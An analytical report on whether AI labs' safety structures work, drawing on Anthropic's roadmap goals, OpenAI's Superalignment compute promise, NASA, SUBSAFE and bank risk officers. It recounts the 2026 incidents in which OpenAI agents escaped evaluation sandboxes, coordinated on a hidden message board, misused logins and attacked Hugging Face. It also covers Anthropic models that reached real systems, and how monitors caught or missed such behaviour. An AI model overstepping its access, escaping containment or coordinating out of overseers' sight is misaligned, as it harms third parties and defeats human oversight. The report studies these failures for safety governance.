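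Labs that wait for such an emergency before doing planned safety work will do it late. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards. Adler called the training pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He said companies also needed to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

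### What became of the roadmap's goals

Anthropic published the first goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026. It hoped that announcing them would act as a "forcing function" for work that crossed departments. A public deadline would push those departments to finish shared work, somewhat as a manager with authority over all of them could.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the wording and target date of each goal the company has completed or substantially changed. Together with the current list, it gives a fairly full record up to 19 October 2026.

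| Goal | Original target | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three long-range security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met: two projects under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met early, on 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Secure research environment, first phase | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly met |
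| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met: Anthropic announced completion on 8 July |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Met early, on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
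| Monitoring of all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open; widened in October |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open; added in October |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open; added in October |

Of the seven goals Anthropic had closed, it met five early or within about a week of the target. It moved one and later broadly met it, and retired one with some of the work undone. This record is better than the capability trap would suggest for work with no customers waiting for it. But several of the early goals were easy to meet, such as choosing a project or writing a report, which don't make a model safer without further work.

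The postponed goal is the clearest example of one kind of safety work displacing another. Anthropic planned to find out what its main systems would look like under extreme security, with isolated networks and tight physical controls, and how much this would reduce productivity. The first phase, an inventory of the components needed and a first estimate of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September so that the people involved could work on company-wide security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety.

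The second reason Anthropic gave was that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, however, it had run workloads in prototype environments, begun putting some of the controls into production, and planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. It had largely left out the physical security controls. If Anthropic had cancelled the project in May, when the case for it looked weak, it would have learned none of this. Postponing the project to a fixed date delayed it by about four and a half months but allowed it to continue.

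By Anthropic's account, staff moved from a long-range security project to more immediate security work, not to a product launch. A separate security team with its own manager might therefore have made the same decision. Only a rule that reserved time for long-range projects could have prevented the move, and such a rule might have left the company's current systems exposed for longer.

Anthropic did much better on its goal for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It had been paying outsiders to find jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme, and wanted an internal method at least as good as all the participants combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success because this was a research problem.

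Anthropic tested the automated system on 8 questions against 3 generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. In these 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic finished nearly three months ahead of its target. The original goal also mentioned chemical weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones.

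This goal had a clear test and a named target to beat. It also offered a quick return, since once it was met, staff could run in two days a search that used to take weeks. Repenning and Sterman found that improvement programmes with quick returns did better at the carmaker they studied, and the same may be true here. But one success isn't enough to separate the effect of a quick return from that of a good technical idea.

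Anthropic retired a goal of regularly checking a representative sample of its training data and rewards against Claude's Constitution, a public document describing the character and principles the company wants its model to have. It tried the check, found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped doing it routinely. A later run also found nothing. Dropping a duplicate check is sensible if the check takes time from more useful work, but it is riskier if the data change quickly, because the check might find something after the next overhaul.

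Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended when it set the goal. It did keep the Constitution public and now reports in its assessments how well models follow it. After October, however, the roadmap had no alignment goal with a target date, only a continuing plan to update the Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. The company said it was still considering which goals would be most effective. Alignment research is probably harder to schedule than security work, but it is also the easiest work for a team to postpone without anyone noticing.

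Anthropic sets these goals, decides whether it has met them and can change them at any time, though it says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it couldn't meet it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called the company's wider policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and said the roadmap was fully subject to change. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive an unredacted version, so they can check more than the public. For example, the company-wide security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, and outsiders would have to trust Anthropic's count.

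Outside reviewers have sometimes had to rely on the company's account too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers were not checking the freeze or the roadmap.

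A company can also get its own record wrong accidentally. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and reported three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the search missed a set of transcripts. The company found a fourth incident in August while preparing material for METR. Knowing that outsiders would see the files seems to have improved the search.

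### OpenAI's promise of computing power

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This seemed to be unusually strong protection, since compute was probably the resource the team could least do without. Researchers need it to train and test models.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team received far less than that before OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. Its share came out of the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but the team's requests were routinely refused. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among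 those involved in the decisions.

One of the sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The promise could mean 20 units in each of the four years, 20 units spread evenly at 5 a year, or 20 units with only one or two at first and most in the final year. In the last case, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in 2023 and still claimed to be on schedule. And because the promise covered only power secured by July 2023, the promised amount would be a smaller share of the total as the company added more. If the company was using 400 units by the fourth year, 5 units would be little more than 1% of its computing power.

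Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, so their accounts are harder to test. OpenAI didn't respond to his requests for comment. The sources agreed that the team never got close to 20%, and their accounts matched Jan Leike's public complaint about struggling for computing power. They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when co-leader Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned days later. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

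Either way, the team depended on having a powerful advocate. Sutskever did not return to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure its allocation. The remaining staff, about 25 people, still did some research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one source said the shortage had held back their more ambitious ideas.

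The promise didn't amount to protected time, because executives could give the computing power to other projects. To protect the allocation, the company could have stated how many chip-hours the team would get each quarter and required the board to approve any reduction. It would also have needed to publish how many the team received, because a team that depends on executives for future computing power can't easily complain about a shortfall.

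Altman and Brockman answered Leike by describing a different approach to safety, with "a very tight feedback loop," rigorous testing, and more attention to models under development than to theories about later ones. Given that view, OpenAI might reasonably have wanted to give Superalignment less than it had promised. It did not say so while the team existed, so the researchers could not rely on the promise or plan for a smaller budget.

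By August 2026, OpenAI was also using computing power for a new system to monitor its riskiest work. According to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the system adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. The figure matches OpenAI's 2023 promise only by coincidence. That promise was for a share of a fixed stock of computing power for research on future models, while the amount used for monitoring rises and falls with the work being monitored. If a covered training run uses 1,000 chip-hours, monitoring it uses roughly another 200.

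A monitoring cost built into each training run is easier to protect than a research budget, because nobody has to apply for it every quarter and a manager who wants to skip it has to turn the monitoring off. It also grows when the lab trains more. But the money goes to monitoring existing models, so a lab could monitor every run thoroughly and still do no research on the problems that monitoring can't catch.

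### Earlier interviews with responsible AI staff

Researchers had heard similar complaints from technology companies before labs began publishing safety roadmaps. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed people who worked on making AI fair and accountable, and found that companies commonly acted only when outsiders such as journalists or regulators pushed them to. Responsible AI work was also neglected because it was unclear whose job it was.

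In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed staff who were trying to get product teams to adopt ethical practices. These staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and their results were hard to express in the measures that managers rewarded. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. An ethics specialist might spend months persuading a product manager to test for bias, then have to start again with a new manager.

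Both studies mostly concern harms such as discrimination, at companies that were not all training frontier models. They relied on interviews with small numbers of people who had chosen this work and might be inclined to blame their employers for setbacks, and neither measured how many tasks got finished. Still, their findings suggest that OpenAI's difficulties weren't peculiar to Superalignment or its leaders. Ali and colleagues also found that people took personal risks when they raised ethical problems, which budgets and target dates don't account for. Someone with reserved hours would have time to investigate a problem but might still decide it was safer not to report the result.

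## Does an independent safety function change decisions? Evidence from spaceflight, submarines and banks

Safety staff who report a problem still have to persuade someone to act on it. An independent safety function is meant to make this easier because its staff don't report to the managers whose work they review or depend on them for funding. AI labs have little experience with such functions, but NASA, the US Navy and large banks have more. Outsiders can see how accidents and losses at these organizations changed, though they rarely learn which decisions were reversed because independent staff objected.

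### What went wrong with Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

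During the flight, a team of engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Shuttle managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without pictures that might have shown it. They relied on a computer model, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Their first briefing took 40 minutes, but the managers running the mission heard a three-minute version. Safety staff sat in on the engineers' and managers' discussions but said very little.

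The board blamed this silence partly on how safety work was funded. The shuttle programme decided how much safety oversight it needed and bought that oversight from safety offices at NASA's centres, so the people checking the programme depended on it for their jobs. One safety official in Houston represented his centre, the programme and NASA headquarters, and was expected to give an independent assessment of his own activities before each launch.

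The programme also controlled waivers to its own technical requirements. NASA listed 4,222 shuttle hazards that could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them (77%) had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

After the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority. In 1990 Congress's auditors warned that safety staff at the centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they oversaw, and this had not changed by 2003. So NASA's safety chief reported separately to the head of the agency but did not control the people who checked the shuttle.

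More independence might not have been enough to save *Columbia*, because safety officers with a secure budget but no analysis of their own might still have stayed quiet. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that safety staff usually had less information and weaker analysis than the people they were challenging. System safety engineers worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on the shuttle's design, as supporters of integration would expect.

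### The power to set the rules

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own budget and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff. Board member Stephen Turcotte told the journalist Graham Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

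A reviewer who controls the rules has more power than one who advises on each launch. Over 22 years, shuttle managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Under the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's plan, someone who wasn't responsible for launches would have decided whether a strike was an anomaly, and a programme manager who wanted to ignore it would have needed that person's agreement.

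SpaceNews reported that NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, called this one of the board's most difficult organisational recommendations when he appointed a retired admiral to help carry it out. NASA first gave the authority to individual experts, called warrant holders, and paid them from a central fund. They had the same standing as programme managers on matters of human safety, and headquarters settled disagreements. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that even the least influential employee could now reach Rex Geveden, the chief engineer, with no more than two complaints, and that putting the system fully into effect had been his biggest challenge.

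Under a new administrator, NASA soon replaced the warrant holders and moved their authority into its existing engineering departments. Engineers could again work closely with the programmes, but disputes still went up a separate chain of command. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* now list three technical authorities, for engineering, safety, and health. According to a presentation published by the National Academies, a safety lead paid by a project can support the process but doesn't hold technical authority. So NASA separated the budget and reporting line without moving all the experts into a separate organisation.

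The shuttle's later safety record is almost useless for judging this reform. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the last 22. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of completing those 22 flights without a loss would still have been about two in three.

### How later reviews judged NASA

In 2018 NASA reviewed whether it was still meeting the board's intentions. According to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), senior managers kept the structure and the independent funding, but asked for clearer roles and told the finance chief to identify gaps in funding. Staff were to learn how to take a dissenting opinion up the hierarchy, which suggests that some still didn't know how 15 years after the *Columbia* accident.

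A more serious test came in June 2024, when two astronauts flew to the International Space Station in Boeing's new Starliner capsule. Several thrusters failed on the way, and the capsule temporarily lost the ability to manoeuvre. NASA published an investigation of the flight in February 2026. The agency wanted two companies to be able to carry astronauts, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, admitted that this aim had influenced engineering and operational decisions. NASA had technical authorities throughout, but they evidently did not prevent that influence.

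One reason may be that NASA knew too little about the capsule. Aerospace America reported that NASA's light oversight of Boeing had left the agency without the knowledge to certify Starliner confidently. Investigations into problems on earlier uncrewed flights had often stopped before finding the underlying cause. An independent engineer can't do much to challenge a contractor's explanation if her agency hasn't collected the data.

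NASA eventually made the cautious decision to bring Starliner back empty and leave the astronauts on the station until March 2025. This went against its hopes for the flight and might be an example of technical staff changing a decision. But in its announcement of the investigation, NASA attributed the decision to flight data and ground tests and did not say who argued for it.

NASA did not classify the flight as a mishap in its most serious category until February 2026. In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, Susan Helms, the chair of NASA's outside safety panel, supports declaring mishaps promptly. A declaration guarantees an investigation by people independent of the teams involved. The delay shows why it matters who classifies a problem. Even a well-funded independent investigator may have to wait for someone else to declare a mishap.

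NASA says the same panel's latest annual report lists technical authority, workforce and budgets among the agency's biggest challenges. SpaceQ reported that budget cuts would reduce NASA's staff to the lowest level since 1960, and that the panel feared a loss of technical oversight. Separate funding protects safety staff from a programme manager's cuts, but not from cuts to the whole agency.

### How the Navy certifies submarines

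The Columbia board took the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, as one of its models. The Navy created it in June 1963, two months after the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive with 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), his testimony to Congress, says that a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. *Thresher* had about 3,000 such joints. During its last maintenance, the shipyard tested only 145 of them because testing wasn't allowed to delay the vessel, and found that 14% were substandard. At the same rate, about 420 of the 3,000 would have been substandard.

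SUBSAFE divides the power to approve work among three groups. Programme managers build and maintain submarines, and are responsible for cost, schedule and compliance with the safety requirements. Technical authorities set those requirements and decide whether to allow exceptions. A safety and quality assurance office manages SUBSAFE and audits the work. This resembles the three lines model, except that the second group both sets the rules and challenges how others apply them.

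Before a submarine goes to sea for trials, its programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official while the other two groups attend. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. If the record of a weld is missing, the safety office doesn't have to prove that the weld will fail, because the Navy has no basis for certifying it, however skilled the welder was.

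The groups are not fully separate, however. The official who certifies a submarine after major maintenance also runs the directorate that contains the safety office and the office with technical authority over submarines. Both offices are independent of the programme manager, but not of that official. The groups' power to stop certification and the strict rules about evidence may therefore matter more than their separation on the organisation chart.

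### Did SUBSAFE prevent losses?

By the Navy's count, it lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. After that, up to Sullivan's testimony in October 2003, it lost only *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the programme would not have prevented its loss, though the cause remains disputed. NAVSEA, the command that runs SUBSAFE, has since repeated that the Navy has never lost a certified submarine.

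At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. But many other things changed. The earlier period includes two world wars, with hurried construction and inexperienced crews, and much of the fleet was small boats with primitive equipment. The earlier rate is also slightly inflated because the Navy's count starts in the year it first lost a submarine at sea and ends with the loss of *Thresher*.

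The years just before SUBSAFE make a fairer comparison. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost *Cochino* after a fire, *Stickleback* after a collision, and *Thresher*. At that rate it would have lost about seven submarines in the next 40 years, so losing only one is still an impressive improvement. But SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out and help a submarine recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, and SUBSAFE doesn't prevent collisions. If *Thresher* is the only one of the three that SUBSAFE was designed to prevent, the expected number of similar losses falls to about two. The Navy would then have had roughly a one-in-nine chance of no such losses even if safety hadn't improved.

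The safety office's independence can't explain the whole record either, because the Navy made it independent only in 1985, after 22 years without losing a certified submarine. Reviews around that time found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. Sullivan presents this as a problem the Navy caught and corrected, which is some evidence that audits worked. The complacency also shows that strict rules had not been enough to keep people careful.

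The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch and isn't under pressure to meet cost or schedule targets. Launches it had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The board credited the checks with significantly reducing engineering errors, though some of the difference may instead come from more mature rockets or larger budgets.

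### Stronger risk officers at banks

Researchers can compare many more organisations in banking. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at 74 large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and well paid relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and had members with banking experience.

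Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's tail risk, its exposure to rare but severe losses, by how far its share price fell on average on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share performance during it. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher index in one year also tended to have lower tail risk the next year.

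A bank may appoint a powerful risk officer because it is already cautious, in which case the officer might not be what keeps its risk low. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time. This removes permanent differences in caution between banks and tests whether a bank's risk falls after its risk management becomes stronger. They also allowed for the possibility that past risk had led a bank to strengthen its controls. But a new chief executive who wants a safer bank might both promote the risk officer and stop buying risky mortgages. Risk would then fall after the promotion, even if the officer never changed a decision.

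The index largely measures seniority, pay and the quality of the risk committee. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) looked more directly at reporting lines. It found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Banks with more independent directors didn't generally do better. This may be because independent directors are useful only if they hear about risks from someone the chief executive doesn't control.

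This is weaker evidence of cause and effect because it compares different banks during a single crisis. Aebi and colleagues controlled for the board's size and independence and for the chief executive's shareholding, but how worried the directors already were is hard to measure, and a board that insists on hearing from its risk officer is probably more worried than most. Good returns in a crisis are also an indirect measure of caution. They don't show whether a risk officer ever stopped a trade, or how much harm a bank did to people who didn't own its shares.

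### What carries over to AI labs

The Navy's safety staff can refuse to certify a submarine because its papers don't meet a written requirement, but a reviewer at an AI lab often has no such requirement to cite. If she thinks a model has a 5% chance of deceiving its users in a dangerous way and the launch manager thinks it has a 1% chance, there is no accepted test to settle the argument. Even with a veto, she would have to rely on her own judgement, and executives could easily call her unreasonable.

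Some safety work at labs is closer to the Navy's. Suppose a lab requires its monitoring system to record every session before a training run can continue, and a reviewer finds from the logs that it missed 3 of 1,000 sessions. The reviewer can stop the run without estimating how dangerous the model is. Labs could write similar rules for access to model weights, blocks on outgoing network traffic, and the repair of flawed training environments. Anthropic's certificates for repaired environments were a step in this direction.

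Such rules work best against failures that people already understand. The Navy knew that water could enter through a bad joint, and banks have long records of borrowers who didn't repay. OpenAI didn't know about the flaws that let its models reach Hugging Face, so a reviewer with a complete checklist might still have approved the test environment. A lab would also need people who look for new kinds of failure and can get the rules changed when they find one.

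Where no rule exists, a lab can still decide who has to prove what. *Columbia*'s engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, and managers controlled the evidence. At a lab, a reviewer might have to show that a model is dangerous while the launch team controls the computing power she needs for tests. The lab could instead make the launch team show that particular safeguards work, and give the reviewer enough computing power to check. Demanding proof that a model can never cause harm would be unreasonable, because no team could provide it.

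Labs also release models faster than the Navy builds submarines, so waivers could accumulate quickly. If a lab released three models a year, granted five waivers for each and resolved only six waivers a year, it would have 27 unresolved after three years. Each might look harmless alone, as many of the shuttle's waivers probably did. An independent reviewer could set a date for each waiver to expire unless she renewed it.

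The Navy also doesn't lose customers to a competitor while a submarine awaits certification. The Columbia board noted that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressures. A lab, by contrast, can lose revenue and investors if it delays a launch. Banks face competition too, but government supervisors can examine their books and require them to hold more capital. A lab that copied the Navy's structure without outside enforcement would probably get less from it, because the executives who gave the reviewer her veto could take it away during a difficult launch.

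Independent review also requires experts who could otherwise be building models. Banks can recruit from a large profession of risk managers, but few people understand frontier training well enough to challenge the researchers who run it. If a lab moved ten of these people into a separate department, they might no longer understand the newest systems after a few years away from daily research. A lab with few specialists could avoid this with something like NASA's later arrangement. The specialists would stay among the engineers, but their pay would come from a central budget and someone outside the project would decide their promotions.

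## Do warnings travel between teams? The incidents of summer 2026

Even a reviewer with the power to stop an evaluation needs to be told when something is wrong with it. OpenAI staff noticed related misbehaviour three times in the eight weeks before the company discovered that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Each time, the models kept running or were running again within days.

### Who knew what

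The table shows these warnings up to the day OpenAI recognised its own agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). It is based on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | Who knew | What they treated it as | Who had not heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team that saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI does not say | The leaders of incident response, who still didn't know about the message board in early July |
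| 27 June | On-call responders, after a security alert | Activity by a cybersecurity evaluation that could continue | The same leaders |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders and their leaders, after an outage | A break-in to an internal software service | The leaders did not know that agents were exchanging messages, or why it mattered |
| 8–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI | Nobody had noticed the attack | Hugging Face did not know who was attacking it |
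| 17 July | Staff who contacted Hugging Face after it announced a break-in | Somebody else's attack, which might have exposed OpenAI's data | Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Responders, after another security alert | Unexpected behaviour in an evaluation | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | An attack by OpenAI's agents | The public, until the next day |

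Agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, and by 26 May some agents had got out of their test environment. OpenAI doesn't name the team that noticed or say whom that team told. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research run used other people's logins to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this activity to the July attack. But if anyone had traced the activity at the time, Hugging Face could have learned more than six weeks before the attack that OpenAI's agents were misusing its users' logins.

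The responders who received the June alert traced the activity to ExploitGym, the evaluation in which models try to exploit software flaws, and found that agents were using the message board and moving through OpenAI's network. But the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI doesn't give their reason. They may have thought that an evaluation of hacking skills was bound to produce activity that looked like hacking.

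A week later, the agents used the service that hosted their message board so heavily that it became unavailable. This time responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service, and the responders took it offline.

OpenAI finally identified its agents by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the logins after a break-in on its own systems, and had come across one of OpenAI's servers while investigating. The companies put their evidence together within a day. Inside OpenAI, by contrast, news of the message board had not reached the incident response leaders in the eight days after the June alert.

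### Why the July repair was firefighting

Urgent operational work usually ends when the symptom stops, and in early July the symptom was an outage. OpenAI had a rebuilt version of the service running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. It also removed a login that the agents had shared, closed the routes it knew they had used, and reported a flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had again left their test environment, and by the following afternoon they had a new message board.

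The causes of the agents' behaviour were still there when the evaluations resumed. ExploitGym still included the 198 unsolved tasks that had led many agents to look for ways out. OpenAI later found that agents given more time to work were also more likely to join the message board. Some agents had been trained during the weeks when the first message board existed. Nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning during the evaluation.

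Some of the repair had lasting value. Removing the shared login made one kind of break-in harder to repeat, and JFrog could fix the flaw for its other customers. The responders couldn't have known everything OpenAI later learned from reviewing millions of records, but they could have learned about the message board from colleagues who had found it on 27 June. They might then have asked why the agents were cooperating, instead of only how the agents had got into the service.

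The outage also got a much stronger response than either earlier warning. Agents reaching the internet without permission probably didn't interrupt anyone's work, but researchers whose evaluations depended on the service would have noticed quickly when it failed. Improvement work would have meant keeping the evaluations closed while someone removed the impossible tasks, added monitoring and tested the new barriers. OpenAI began much of this after 20 July.

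### Lost information or no duty to stop

Boundaries between teams may explain why warnings were missed. Casar (2026), an American congressman who wrote to Anthropic about its own incidents, summarised OpenAI's account of late May as a failure to escalate the significance of what the team had seen. OpenAI says this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit its categories of safety and security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. For example, a researcher might interpret an agent's behaviour as cheating on a task, while a security engineer would treat it as an intrusion.

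The clearest loss of information, however, seems to have happened within incident response. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it on 5 and 6 July. If both groups belonged to the same part of the company, moving safety staff into or out of research would not have helped. A written handover listing every open concern about the service might have helped.

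Another explanation is that nobody had the duty and authority to stop the evaluations. This fits the events of 27 June better, because the warning did reach people who understood much of what was happening, and they advised against stopping. It isn't clear who made the final decision. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it, which suggests this was unclear before.

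But OpenAI's responders evidently could act when they thought it necessary. They took the service offline on 5 July, and on 19 July they began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after an alert. So it is more plausible that they had no duty to stop an evaluation than that they had no authority to do so. Apparently no rule required them to stop one when agents communicated secretly or moved through the company's network.

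Stopping the evaluations on 27 June would have given OpenAI two weeks to find out what was wrong before the breach of Hugging Face. It might not have used that time well, since it interrupted the evaluations in early July and then restarted them with most of the causes still in place. The lost information mattered at that point because whoever approved the restart needed to know that agents had been cooperating, and the leaders of incident response couldn't have told them.

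The missing duty therefore best explains the June failure, and the lost information helps to explain the hasty restart in July. There is too little evidence to say which explanation fits late May. The team that saw the misbehaviour may have told nobody, which would be a communication problem, or it may have told a manager who decided to carry on, which would point to the missing duty, as in June.

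Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlights the same missed warnings but relies on the company's report. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis of the attack, with access to about 1,300 agent transcripts and some staff. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore starts after all three warnings, so it is good evidence about what the agents did but not about how staff handled the warnings.

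OpenAI was also moving its safety teams under a research executive that July. Staff had received two of the three warnings before July, and the overlap in timing doesn't establish that the reorganisation caused anyone to miss a warning. The evidence would be stronger if someone who should have passed on a warning had just lost their manager or changed jobs, but OpenAI has not published the names or reporting lines that would show this.

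### Anthropic looked only after OpenAI's disclosure

At OpenAI, people saw the warnings but didn't act on them effectively. Anthropic has not reported having any warning before it searched its old records. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found three incidents, which it disclosed a week later. The earliest was from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, as Casar pointed out. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

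All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but the partner's test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

Sampling can miss rare events. The four incidents involved seven evaluation runs in total. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 5% of its transcripts, an illustrative figure, it would have had about a 30% chance of including at least one of the seven. The automated reviewer would still have needed to recognise that the systems under attack were real.

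Anthropic admitted that its spring security effort had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". That effort began in the same month as the earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July. Anthropic had set aside a great deal of time for security, but its plan for that time left out evaluations, where its models were getting into real systems.

The boundary in this case was between two companies. The partner built the test environment and Anthropic supplied the model, so each might have expected the other to check the internet connection. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone at either company had noticed unexpected network traffic, whether they had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. He said Anthropic had not answered his earlier question about whether anyone had noticed anything unusual. If nobody was responsible for the logs, Anthropic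 might not have received a warning however well its own teams communicated.

Anthropic also changed its account of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A lab that accepted only the July description might give the whole problem to the people who configure test environments, even though the later findings also concern the people who train the models.

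Anthropic now expects outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed. They should also check that the task is solvable and run a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes beyond its instructions. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

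Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. This gives METR a better chance of finding out who should have noticed than it had at OpenAI, where its work covered one week.

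### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning to cover reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. Severe alerts can page staff at any hour, and staff must rule out the alert or pause the activity within 30 minutes. Even if staff meet both limits, a dangerous run could continue for an hour.

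The second limit gives staff a duty as well as a power, and the duty seems to have been missing in June. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real. If the rule had existed and covered their alert, they would have had to pause the evaluation even if they thought the activity was harmless. They could still have avoided pausing it by arguing that the alert was false because hacking was the purpose of the evaluation. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and this list would weaken that argument.

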